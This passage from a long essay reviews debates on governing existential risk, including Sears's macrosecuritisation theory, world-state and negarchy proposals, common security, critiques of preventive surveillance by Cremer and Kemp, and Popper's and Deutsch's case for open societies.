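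Rivalry also makes states careless. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Rivals may also lose control of a war that neither wanted to become nuclear. Lewis-Jones describes a war game about a conflict over Taiwan in which three of 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. A game cannot measure how often this would happen in reality, but it shows how steps that look sensible can lead to nuclear war.

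Anyone who acts for humanity must first decide what humanity needs. Hobson and Corry (2023), in an article also called *Existential security*, fear that a global security elite would make that decision. Sears also worried about this. In reflections from 2020, quoted by Belfield (2023) in *Nathan Sears*, he asked who defines "humanity" and for what ends, and admitted that his own work obscured differences between communities.

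### Why great powers fail to act together

Sears's doctoral dissertation, which he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*), examined why, if all states need humanity to survive, they so seldom act as though they do. He called this problem macrosecuritisation failure, which occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard tries to securitise an issue on behalf of all humanity, but states do not respond strongly enough.

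In Sears's theory, the great powers decide the outcome, because no world body has the authority to declare an emergency for humanity or the means to deal with one. They can act if they agree that the threat to humanity comes first, but do not when they treat one another as the main threat. Sears proposed defining a great power by its capacity to destroy humanity. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only the United States, Russia and China qualified. France, Britain and India did not, although all three have nuclear weapons.

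Leaders hear two competing stories about the same danger. In the "humanity" story the enemy is the technology, while in the "national" story it is the rival who might get the technology first. Supporters of either story can agree about how destructive the weapon is. Greater destructiveness strengthens the case for banning the weapon, but it also makes it more frightening to face a rival who has it without having it oneself.

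Sears used three variables to explain which story wins:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** When one state is rising and another declining, each has more reason to fear what the other will do with an advantage.
- **The power and interests of domestic actors.** Scientists, armed forces, companies and officials all try to persuade the government, and some have much better access to it than others.
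- **Leaders' beliefs about threats.** A president who already sees the rival as implacable will hear a warning about a new weapon differently from one who does not.

When these conditions favour the national story, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger, and macrosecuritisation fails.

Sears studied three cases closely and others more briefly. The three were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the treaty banning biological weapons, and AI since 2014. He judged that efforts on four of the ten issues he considered had at least partly succeeded: the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. Belfield doubts that the biological weapons treaty was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, and suggests that Sears left out a success, limits on missile defence. With only ten cases, reclassifying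 one or two changes the results considerably.

It is also hard to tell whether the stories cause the outcomes. A shift in power between two states could make them tell the national story and, separately, make them refuse to disarm. In Sears's favour, the same two superpowers cooperated on some dangers during the Cold War and not on others, so their rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. But restraint also meant giving up more in some cases than in others. Stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs, which is much easier to agree on than disarming.

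Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain the failures differently in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, and illustrate this with the atomic energy discussions of the 1940s and the climate debates of 1987 to 1992.

Lewis-Jones thinks nuclear states are protecting their identity. He uses the idea of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A familiar enemy can satisfy that need, so a state may maintain a hostile relationship even though it could kill the state's own people. He points to NATO's statement that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. On this account, disarmament would weaken a nuclear power's sense of identity even if it made the country safer.

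A simpler possibility is that states keep their weapons because they cannot be sure their rivals would give theirs up. In 1946 the US military chiefs wrote that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating would not be enough. A perfect guarantee might persuade a nuclear power to disarm if the obstacle is distrust, but not if it is identity. Nobody has ever been able to offer such a guarantee, which raises the question of what kind of institution could.

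### A world state

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig thinks that only a world state could reliably prevent nuclear war. He considers four less drastic approaches. Governments can try to keep deterrence stable, which is roughly what they do now. People can come to see nuclear weapons as abhorrent and absurd, as they came to see slavery. One country, in practice the United States, can seek enough superiority to win a nuclear war. Or weapons can spread to more states, on the theory that fear will keep all of them peaceful. Each approach leaves several sovereign states with nuclear weapons and no higher authority that can prevent their use. Even if most people came to abhor the weapons, attitudes could later change back.

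Craig expects that combination to lead to nuclear war eventually. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Craig's alternative is a "Weberian" world state, after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force. Craig takes the details from the political theorist Alexander Wendt, who gives such a state four features: a monopoly of force, subjects who accept that force as legitimate, the ability to make and enforce law over all of them, and the ability to act as a single body. Craig concentrates on the monopoly, which would require the world state to take every nuclear weapon from existing states and prevent any smaller group from building new ones. If even one great power kept its arsenal, the world state could not enforce a law against it without risking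 nuclear war, and would either fight or fall apart.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees with Craig that sovereign states and nuclear weapons cannot safely coexist for ever. But he rejects the world state because governments kill their own subjects as well as foreigners. If people want a government in order to stay alive, their problem would not be solved by one that could kill with impunity and that nobody could flee. Lerner (2018) goes further in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, arguing that a world sovereign with modern technology and a crusading belief in its mission to save mankind would endanger humanity's future more than separate nations do.

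This is the most serious objection to a world state, and the arithmetic that supports Craig can also support his critics. If a world state had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming an irreversible tyranny, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 39 per cent. A world state is worthwhile only if its own annual risk is well below the risk it removes. Nobody knows either figure, and comparing them is difficult because the current system has about eight decades of history while a world state has none.

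Lerner also warns of groupthink, which would be harder to correct in a singleton with no other government to learn from. A world state could have a monopoly on weapons without controlling opinion, and could leave science, health and most other policy to its members. But it would still have to decide weapons policy for everyone, and mistakes there would do the most harm.

Craig himself notes that trying to replace the present order could unsettle it and start the war that the change was meant to prevent. States with nuclear weapons would have to give them up to a body that did not yet have the power to protect them.

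### Restraint without a ruler

Deudney wants an order he calls negarchy, in which states would bind one another through shared laws and strong arms control institutions, with power divided so that no part could dominate the rest. It differs from both anarchy, in which nobody has authority over states, and hierarchy, in which one ruler commands them. He argues that it is a mistake to imagine a world government as an enlarged nation-state. Nation-states built up armies and strong executives largely to deal with foreign enemies. A government of the whole world would have no foreigners to fight, so its designers could leave out the machinery that tyrants use.

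Jebari and Adler summarise the practical side as demobilising, separating and slowing down the means of destruction. A state might keep fewer warheads, store them away from its missiles and require several authorities to agree before using them. In an interview with Deudney for the World Government Research Network, Cabrera gives an example from Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, in which a global agency could hold part of the launch codes. Neither the government nor the agency could then launch the weapons alone.

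The arrangement's obvious weakness is that a state that physically holds a warhead can try to replace its lock. Separation and delay help, because a cheat would need time to reassemble its forces, during which others could see what it was doing. They help much less if several states cheat at once, or if one has hidden a few complete weapons. Craig's world state would face the same hidden weapons but could respond with its own arsenal.

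Deudney thinks states are far more likely to accept mutual, verified cuts than to give a central body decisive military power. Craig answers that no powerful supranational arms control body has appeared during or since the Cold War, and that institutions constrain nuclear states no more now than they did sixty years ago. He also thinks the order Deudney proposes would amount to a Pax Americana, a peace on American terms. Its liberal principles and many of its inspectors would come from the West, so illiberal nuclear powers would see it as a way for their rival to disarm them.

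That criticism is convincing, but it also applies to a world state. A government that distrusts Western inspectors would hardly trust a Western-run monopoly on nuclear force. Craig accepts that nuclear powers would reject a world government that one of them dominated. He answers that the great powers must compromise on one that none of them dominates, and must do so before a nuclear war makes it too late. He doesn't explain what would make them compromise now. Deudney has the better case on feasibility, because states could adopt his measures one at a time and stop if a rival cheated.

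Lerner's objection about accountability applies to both proposals, and perhaps especially to Deudney's, in which power would be spread across many institutions. Voters can remove a national government, but they may not know which international agency made a decision. The reply is that national elections also leave a large gap in accountability. A nuclear winter could starve people who have no vote in Washington, Moscow or Beijing, and who cannot now remove the leaders who might cause it. A global agency with a narrow task and published rules could be a little more accountable to them than foreign governments now are. Whether it would be depends on its design, and Lerner is right to be wary of proposals that leave the design vague.

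### Security with an adversary

Lewis-Jones finds the urgency of both Craig and Deudney persuasive, but thinks neither explains why fear of nuclear war has not already produced the institutions they want. He blames the attachment to an enemy, so he wants to change that relationship. His goal is common security, an idea the Palme Commission on disarmament put forward in 1982. Under this approach, states seek security with their adversaries instead of against them, on the reasoning that neither side can be safe from nuclear war while the other is afraid.

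He wants the great powers to restore relations and disarm under such an arrangement, which would replace the American-led order entirely. He regards NATO as an enlarged form of national security because it protects its members by threatening states outside the alliance. To persuade liberal states, he appeals to their values. He thinks a country that claims to respect human rights while preparing to kill millions of civilians has an incoherent identity, and that it could recover a coherent one by disarming. Illiberal states might join if the arrangement protected their national power.

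Common security has the advantage that no government has to submit to a new authority. Under it, each state would also try to make itself safer by making its enemy feel safer. This would change the calculation in the two-state example above, because a state would count a programme that frightened its rival as a harm to itself.

The argument from identity is less convincing. Liberal states have lived with the supposed contradiction since 1945, and many of their citizens see none because they believe nuclear weapons protect liberal government. An illiberal state that values its nuclear status may feel no comparable discomfort. Common security also does not by itself resolve the fear of cheating. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, a 2025 conference paper on NATO and Russia, acknowledges that putting humanity's survival first would have significant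 drawbacks and bring its own securitisation risk.

### The prediction that the world will unite

Jebari and Adler differ in predicting global governance rather than campaigning for it. They define a world system of governance by its effects. It would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, have the accepted authority to settle disputes, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, but so would Deudney's negarchy or a close union of sovereign states like a worldwide European Union.

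Their interest is in the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Much of the case for caring about the distant future depends on this. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe within ten centuries would be

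1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

and a very long future would be unlikely whatever people did today. Something has to bring the risk down, and Jebari and Adler think global governance could.

Making humanity's survival the aim of security policy would reduce existential risk by making great-power war less likely, ending arms races in which safety comes second, and helping countries share the cost of protection. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) ranks the inability to solve such shared problems among the most evident failures of the nation-state system. Jebari and Adler add that distrust can make even protective technology dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would raise extinction risk, because a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

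The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the benefit would be modest. The United States has 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so a world government that cared about everyone would have roughly 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as the American government has. For China, which has 17 per cent, the factor is only about six. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from removing the rivalry, not from making leaders care more. This is a good reply, because in the example of the two weapons programmes, both governments could care deeply about survival and still build the weapons.

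Lerner would object that separate countries provide redundancy, since one may succeed where another fails. For some tasks he is clearly right. If five independent teams each have a 50 per cent chance of developing a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. But the same formula counts against having many arsenals. If five states each have a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or almost 5 per cent. It therefore makes sense to have many laboratories working on protection and few groups in control of weapons, and a world system could be designed to do both.

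Jebari and Adler base their prediction on three schools of international relations theory. Some realists, who emphasise states' need for security, expect nuclear weapons to make independence too dangerous to keep. Wendt, a constructivist, belongs to a school that emphasises ideas and identity. He argues that people and nations will struggle for recognition as equals until a world state guarantees it, which only a world state can do, and he guesses that this will take about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to make war between states practically impossible.

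The three schools do not all imply global governance, so it matters which of them is right. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues that states fear one another too much to submit to common institutions, and that oceans prevent any one state from conquering the rest. Jebari and Adler answer the second point well by noting that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, drones and cyberattacks have made distance less of an obstacle. They leave the first point for the liberals to dispute, although it matters more to anyone who hopes for global governance without conquest.

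The timing is also doubtful. Jebari and Adler note that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, and that institutions such as the International Criminal Court have multiplied. If such trends continue, they expect a world system within centuries rather than millennia. But such trends can reverse, as trade did between the world wars. Waiting two centuries for the system would mean a 31 per cent chance of catastrophe at Ord's rate of one in six per century.

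Jebari and Adler consider only extinction, and they think a world state and a loose union would have similar effects on that risk. But a permanent world tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, and the two forms of government are unlikely to be equally at risk of becoming one.

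## The argument that security measures strengthen those already in power

Some critics expect the people who already hold the most power to run the systems that Bostrom, Sears and Craig describe, and think this could make the world more dangerous. Cremer and Kemp (2021) make this criticism in detail, from inside the field, in *Democratising Risk*. Cremer was then working at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Much of the rest of the case comes from Hobson and Corry, who were responding to Sears.

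None of them sets out the case as a formal argument, but their criticisms fit together as four premises:

1. Nobody can speak for "humanity" from a neutral position, so whoever defines its survival brings in particular values and interests.
2. People who treat distant and uncertain risks as threats to survival can justify exceptional measures without a clear limit.
3. Existing states would carry out most of these measures, and rulers tend to respond to disasters by tightening their control.
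4. The states and companies with the most power also create many of the worst dangers.

The conclusion is that security measures against existential risk tend to strengthen those already in power and may increase the total risk. These are separate claims, because a secret police force could keep a government in office for decades and still prevent more deaths than it caused.

### Who decides what humanity needs

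People who claimed to speak for humanity or civilisation have often excluded others, classing them with nature as "savages". Hobson and Corry think the word "humanity" can mislead even when it includes everybody. Treating humankind as one endangered population hides the fact that some people cause far more of the danger than others, and some would suffer far more from it. The world also consists of states with very unequal power, so any account of the common interest will reflect a particular standpoint. Hobson and Corry draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules stop applying. Somebody who can define humanity and choose how to protect it has a similar power.

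They present this mainly as a danger, citing past abuses of the idea as evidence. A warning that comes from a particular place can still be correct. If an astronomer in Chile finds an asteroid heading for the Earth, her nationality and employer hardly matter, though they would matter much more if people disagreed about what is worth protecting.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's founders made this kind of disputed choice. They call the founders' outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it has three parts. Transhumanism is the hope of going beyond human biology. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run.

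These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 paper treats a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning nearly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Humanity could therefore live sustainably and fairly for a billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, if it never reached technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp expect that many people would not class this future with extinction in a nuclear war.

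Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the outlook is unusual is suggestive but indirect. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of views that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. No survey had measured what the world's population thought of transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp also point to the field's dependence on very rich donors. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million to work on risks from AI and $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

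They worry most about what somebody could justify with these values. In one calculation they take from Bostrom, there is a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth

0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² expected lives

Almost any sacrifice by people alive today looks small compared with that number, so an aspiring dictator could use the same calculation to defend almost anything.

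However, Bostrom's argument for preventive policing does not depend on this calculation. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has ample reason to prevent the devastation he describes. Rejecting techno-utopian values therefore leaves most of the vulnerable world hypothesis intact.

It does weaken one of his reasons for dismissing a general halt to technology, that stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call this view a trap, because humanity must either build technologies that require mass surveillance or fail by not building them. People who do not regard stagnation as a catastrophe can escape the trap. Ord adds that without further technology natural disasters would eventually destroy humanity, but Cremer and Kemp cite his own estimate that the natural risk is at most about 0.05 per cent per century, less than 1/300 of his one in six estimate for all causes.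 A halt would therefore leave plenty of time to deal with asteroids, if anybody could enforce it. Bostrom doubts that anybody could, and his doubt does not depend on transhumanism.

Ord tries to avoid taking sides by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot tell whether their potential is safe until they know what it is. They accept that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, and propose studying extinction separately from the question of which societies are good. This is sensible, because preventing extinction requires far less agreement about values than protecting "potential" does, and a small group of philosophers has no special right to settle those values for everyone else.

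### When people treat a risk as a threat

Hobson and Corry distinguish between a threat and a risk. A threat is close and has a direct cause, like an army gathering on a border. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible later, like the existence of laboratories that could one day build a weapon. Exceptional measures against an army can end when the army withdraws, but measures against a risk have no obvious end. Building Bostrom's surveillance system in advance would raise the same problem. Hobson and Corry therefore fear that bringing existential risks into security politics could spread exceptional measures further than anyone intended, although they accept that it might also improve preparedness.

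In his 2002 paper, for example, Bostrom imagines tiny self-replicating robots that could destroy the biosphere. He argues that if no treaty controls them, other states must treat a country's decision to develop them as an act of aggression. Those states could then violate the country's sovereignty before it had harmed anybody. This is defensible if the machine really could end all life. But governments would have to judge from outside which research programmes qualify, and a superpower could enforce its judgement against a small country far more easily than a small country could against a superpower.

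Most responses to remote risks are much more routine than this. Insurers handle such risks as ordinary business, and Hobson and Corry note that the concept of risk comes partly from insurance. Governments write fire codes without suspending their constitutions. The limits disappear when people combine the breadth of a risk with the urgency of a threat, as the High-tech Panopticon does by watching everybody all the time for a weapon that nobody has yet invented. A treaty to cut warheads, by contrast, takes power away from the states that sign it. The objection is therefore much stronger against Bostrom's policing than against the mutual restraint that Sears wanted.

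### How rulers respond to disasters

Sears assumed that security works the same way whatever it protects, so he could replace the nation with humankind and keep the rest of the theory. Hobson and Corry doubt this. Ole Wæver, who helped create securitisation theory, based it on how states behaved after the Second World War, when institutions of "national security" were replacing ministries of war. He used it to criticise scholars who wanted to treat poverty or pollution as security issues without considering that security tends to divide the world into "us" and "them". A government that declares humanity's survival a security matter will probably give the job to its existing defence ministry and intelligence agencies.

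American nuclear policy followed this pattern. War could begin suddenly, and the United States gave the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. Cremer and Kemp call this arrangement "thermonuclear monarchy", a term they take from Elaine Scarry. They add that the secrecy around the weapons did little to stop their spread but weakened democratic control of the armed forces. One country's history cannot show that security measures always strengthen those in power, and the response to the ozone hole did not. But nuclear war is the closest precedent for the dangers Bostrom describes.

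Kemp's BBC article *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) gives a more general account. The stomp reflex is the tendency of governments to respond to an emergency by strengthening the people at the top of the state and curtailing everyone else's freedom and influence. Kemp thinks it starts when officials wrongly expect the public to panic. Disaster researchers have found that mass panic is rare and that people usually organise to help one another. The officials then overreact, which researchers call "elite panic". They may send in troops or suppress information, and so lose the public's help and knowledge when they most need it.

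Kemp's example is the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Chinese officials suppressed information about the outbreak, and the rest of the world lost days or weeks in which it could have responded. Taiwan was one of the first places to act, after a health official noticed a popular post about the virus on an online discussion board.

Some organisations also gain from tighter control. Kemp groups intelligence agencies and large technology companies as the "Stalker Complex", because surveillance brings them data, money and influence whether or not it ends the emergency. This incentive is real, but a measure that benefits an agency may still work.

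Kemp concedes that lockdowns saved millions of lives and that emergency power has sometimes worked well. The Roman Republic appointed dictators 95 times in 300 years, and they rarely abused the position. The Senate kept control of the budget, and each dictator had to leave within six months. "Reflex" is therefore too strong a word for a tendency that good rules can restrain. The tendency is still worth worrying about, and Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, also find it plausible that governments use natural disasters as a pretext to gain power.

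The Roman example is less reassuring for existential risk. A six-month limit suits a war or a flood, but an easily made weapon would remain dangerous for as long as people remembered how to make it. Preventive policing would therefore have to be permanent, without the time limit that helped make the Roman dictatorship tolerable.

### Who creates the dangers

Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who control surveillance are often those who create the greatest hazards. They name military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states, and call them the "Agents of Doom". A notice from CSER, Kemp's research centre in Cambridge, quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from one source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

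The argument is plainly right for nuclear weapons, since the United States and Russia own nearly 90 per cent of the world's warheads. It is hard to imagine either government making its own generals and weapons designers wear freedom tags that foreigners could monitor. A surveillance system would probably watch a biology student more closely than a state laboratory, even if the laboratory were far more dangerous.

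Bostrom proposes global governance as a remedy for dangerous states, and in theory he would accept one dominant superpower providing it. That would give a country with one of the largest arsenals even more freedom from outside control. Cremer and Kemp's objection seems decisive against this arrangement unless someone else supervised the superpower's own weapons.

The objection is weaker in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. A government laboratory might make the discovery, but once it leaked, anyone could be an attacker. Restraining the powerful would help only before then, while only a few institutions had the knowledge. This is a good reason to begin with the laboratories, because inspecting a few thousand of them is much cheaper and much less intrusive than watching 8 billion people.

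### Adding the response to the risk

To decide whether stronger states would make the world more dangerous overall, people need a way of counting the harm that protective measures do. The usual approach in this field is to list hazards, such as asteroids and engineered viruses, and ask which could kill everyone. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, prefer a formula from disaster studies:

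Existential risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human societies that makes them more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. A major earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a disaster only if people have built in an earthquake zone (exposure) and their buildings or institutions cannot withstand it (vulnerability). The formula multiplies the three factors, so halving vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard.

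This makes more kinds of protection visible. Humanity depends on a few staple crops, so growing a wider range would help against crop disease, volcanic winters and nuclear winters, even if no one can predict which will come. The title refers to slow and undramatic collapses, in which several modest shocks hit a fragile society. Liu and colleagues also list vulnerabilities that security agencies create deliberately. For example, an intelligence service may find a flaw in the software that runs power stations and keep it secret so that it can attack a rival later, which leaves its own country's power stations open to attack too.

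Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has limits. Diversified crops would not help if a physics experiment destroyed the planet. Resilience would also do little to protect a civilisation in which thousands of people could each destroy a city.

Cremer and Kemp follow climate scientists in adding a fourth element, the response. Their example is a scheme to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might do little direct harm, but if a nuclear war or solar flare stopped it for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly and cause a second catastrophe. Surveillance can create similar problems. As Liu and colleagues point out, AI-enhanced surveillance might catch somebody engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents. It might also locate nuclear forces that a rival had hidden to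 deter a first strike, making war more likely.

The response cannot simply be another factor to multiply, because then a society that did nothing would have a risk of zero. It makes more sense to add it:

Total risk = risk remaining after the measures + risk created by the measures

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, with 0.8 percentage points coming from powerful states and companies and 0.2 from individuals and small groups. Mass surveillance that stopped 90 per cent of the danger from individuals and small groups would remove 0.18 points. But if it also made the states and companies less accountable, and the risk from them rose by a quarter to 1 point, the total would increase to 1.02 per cent. The surveillance would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk from states and companies by less than 22.5 per cent.

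If individuals accounted for 0.8 points and the powerful for 0.2, the same system would remove 0.72 points. The danger from the powerful could then more than quadruple before the surveillance did more harm than good. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. The critics think most of the danger comes from powerful institutions, while Bostrom is preparing for a technology that would shift it to individuals. Each side could be right about the period it has in mind.

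In *Democratising Risk*, the book chapter version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that the study of existential risk itself currently poses a high level of response risk. They support this with historical precedents but do not estimate the size of the risk. Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) reports a later claim by Kemp that wealth inequality is a primary cause of the ecological collapse of societies over the past 12,000 years. If he is right, this would strengthen the case, because concentrating wealth and power would make a society more vulnerable even under well-meaning rulers.

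### Putting risk policy to the public

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to approve policies on existential risk before governments adopt them. Citizens' assemblies would hear evidence, discuss it and vote. Surveys would show which futures people want, and the field would recruit researchers from more varied backgrounds. Kemp also suggests a deliberative jury that could meet at short notice in an emergency.

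The simplest argument for giving everybody a say in how existential risk is handled is fairness, because everybody bears the risk. Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups make better decisions, relying on a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Imagine several people searching for the highest point of a foggy landscape. Each searches in a particular way and stops on finding nothing higher nearby. Experts who trained together tend to stop on the same hill. In a mixed group, when one person is stuck, somebody else may see a way up, so the group can climb higher even if its members are individually worse at searching. The political scientist Hélène Landemore extends this argument to democracy. She argues that because nobody knows in advance which perspective will help solve a problem, including many people is a good way to get the right one.

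The result holds only if the searchers are reasonably competent, if wherever the group gets stuck below the summit at least one member can find a way up, and if they agree about which of two points is higher. The last condition fails when people are deciding how much privacy to give up for safety, since one person's improvement is another's loss. Cremer and Kemp insist that people disagree deeply about such values. Hong and Page's result therefore supports using diverse teams for factual questions, such as how a virus might escape from a laboratory, but it cannot show that an assembly will choose the right amount of surveillance. The case for letting an assembly make that choice has to rest on fairness.

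Voting has a similar limitation. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time when each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, but only about 16 per cent of the time when each has a 45 per cent chance. A large group can therefore amplify the effect of a bias that most voters share. Neglect of unfamiliar disasters may be such a bias. Liu and colleagues count the public's tendency to dismiss disaster scenarios as a vulnerability in its own right, and headlines about the *Terminator* films illustrate this tendency.

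Cremer and Kemp answer that the public is often more cautious than its rulers. Democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. Many experts complain that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This is a fair reply to the claim that voters are reckless, but famines kill voters soon and visibly, so preventing them is weaker evidence of how voters would treat a distant risk, such as a weapon that might be invented in 2080. Citizens' assemblies on climate change provide better evidence, because their members had time to study a slow danger and recommended far-reaching policies, though this supports assemblies more than ordinary elections.

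Three practical problems remain. Voters who have just seen cities destroyed might approve almost anything, so the check may fail just when people need it. An assembly also cannot judge a danger that nobody may describe to it. A small jury could swear to keep the secret, but every extra member would increase the chance of a leak. Finally, it is unclear who would obey a global assembly. A hundred people drawn at random from the world would include about four Americans and 17 Chinese, and neither country's government has offered to be bound by such a vote. Hobson and Corry's question about who speaks for humanity applies here too, although a random sample has a better claim to do so than a security council or academic philosophers.

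Public approval is therefore a valuable check on measures that governments prepare in calm times, but a much less reliable one in a sudden emergency. This strengthens the case for debating emergency powers, and the conditions for ending them, early and in public.

### If the danger is real

Bostrom's defenders can rightly say that Cremer and Kemp misrepresent his argument when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". His argument for these measures is conditional, and he lists many of the same dangers himself.

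Cremer and Kemp anticipate this in a note. Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal, with a "Policy Implications" box that mentions worldwide real-time surveillance, and promoted the idea in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. In a 2021 article for the general public, he told readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to make civilisation safe. A minister could easily remember the surveillance without the conditions attached to it. That is a good reason for Bostrom to have written more about abuse, but it is not evidence against his hypothesis.

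The same distinction applies to the critique as a whole. Cremer and Kemp observe that Stalin used Marx's ideas to justify a dictatorship that Marx never intended, but this doesn't settle whether Marx was right about economics. Likewise, a government could exaggerate the threat of engineered viruses to silence its opponents, and engineered viruses could still kill a billion people. Judging a security measure therefore requires weighing the likelihood of abuse against the danger.

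Leaving things as they are has drawbacks too, and also favours the powerful. Without new rules, nuclear states keep their arsenals and companies decide for themselves what to build. Liu and colleagues list the lack of effective global institutions as a vulnerability. Cremer and Kemp do not defend the status quo either, since they want governments to consider bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies. They cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification in war, which followed a US attempt to lengthen the monsoon in Vietnam and seems to have curtailed research.

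But a ban on a valuable technology would need inspectors, penalties and states willing to impose them, so the critics' remedy depends on some of the powers they distrust. Yet opening weapons laboratories to inspectors, or requiring several people to authorise a nuclear launch, limits those who can already do enormous harm, whereas the Panopticon's freedom tags would give such people more power over everyone else. Cremer and Kemp have a strong case for using measures that restrain the powerful wherever they can work, and for making supporters of mass surveillance show that such measures cannot work before turning to surveillance.

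Cremer and Kemp have no comparable answer to "easy nukes", the scenario in which anybody could make a nuclear weapon. By then it would be too late to inspect laboratories, and an assembly might have only days to deliberate. They reply that there is little evidence that such drastic policies are necessary or effective, and that it is dangerous to base recommendations on speculative thought experiments. This is a reasonable objection to building the Panopticon now, but it would not protect anyone if the speculation turned out to be correct.

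## The argument for open knowledge and dispersed power

Cremer and Kemp offer no way to protect people from easily made weapons without mass surveillance. Liberal and technological optimists think they have one. They claim that openness lowers the risk, because a free society notices its mistakes sooner and invents defences faster than a controlled one. If they are right, the surveillance Bostrom describes would make people less safe as well as less free.

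### Finding mistakes in time

The philosopher Karl Popper made the political half of this argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Because any ruler will sometimes be wrong, he thought people should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage and citizens can remove them without bloodshed, rather than ask who should rule. He took a similar view of science, arguing that no amount of evidence proves a theory but a failed test can refute it, so knowledge grows when people guess boldly and others are free to attack the guesses. He wanted governments to reform society in small steps, since a planner who changes everything at once cannot tell which change did the harm.

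The physicist David Deutsch took this further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge, so evils persist because people do not yet know enough. Nobody can list the dangers that future discoveries will bring, because that would require already knowing what will be discovered. A society therefore has to protect itself by staying good at solving problems it did not foresee, which requires wealth, science and a habit of criticism, since it cannot know in advance what to forbid. Deutsch also thinks the enemies of open societies are at a disadvantage, because they protect their own bad ideas from criticism and so learn more slowly.

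That last point is weaker against a small group than against a rival state, because terrorists do not need to out-think an open society if they can read the research its scientists have published.

Deutsch's main principle also applies to weapons. If physics allows a cheap way to destroy a city, the right knowledge will make it possible. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argues that any deep enough understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Biologists who learn how a virus evades the immune system can build better gene therapies, but someone else can use the same knowledge to build a more dangerous virus. He considers it an open empirical question whether understanding does more good than harm in our universe. Even if a defence against every weapon is possible, nothing guarantees that anyone will find it in time.

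Popper's method has a similar limit. It works well when people survive the mistake and can undo it, as when a parliament repeals a bad tax, but people can't undo the release of a pathogen.

### Dangers and antidotes

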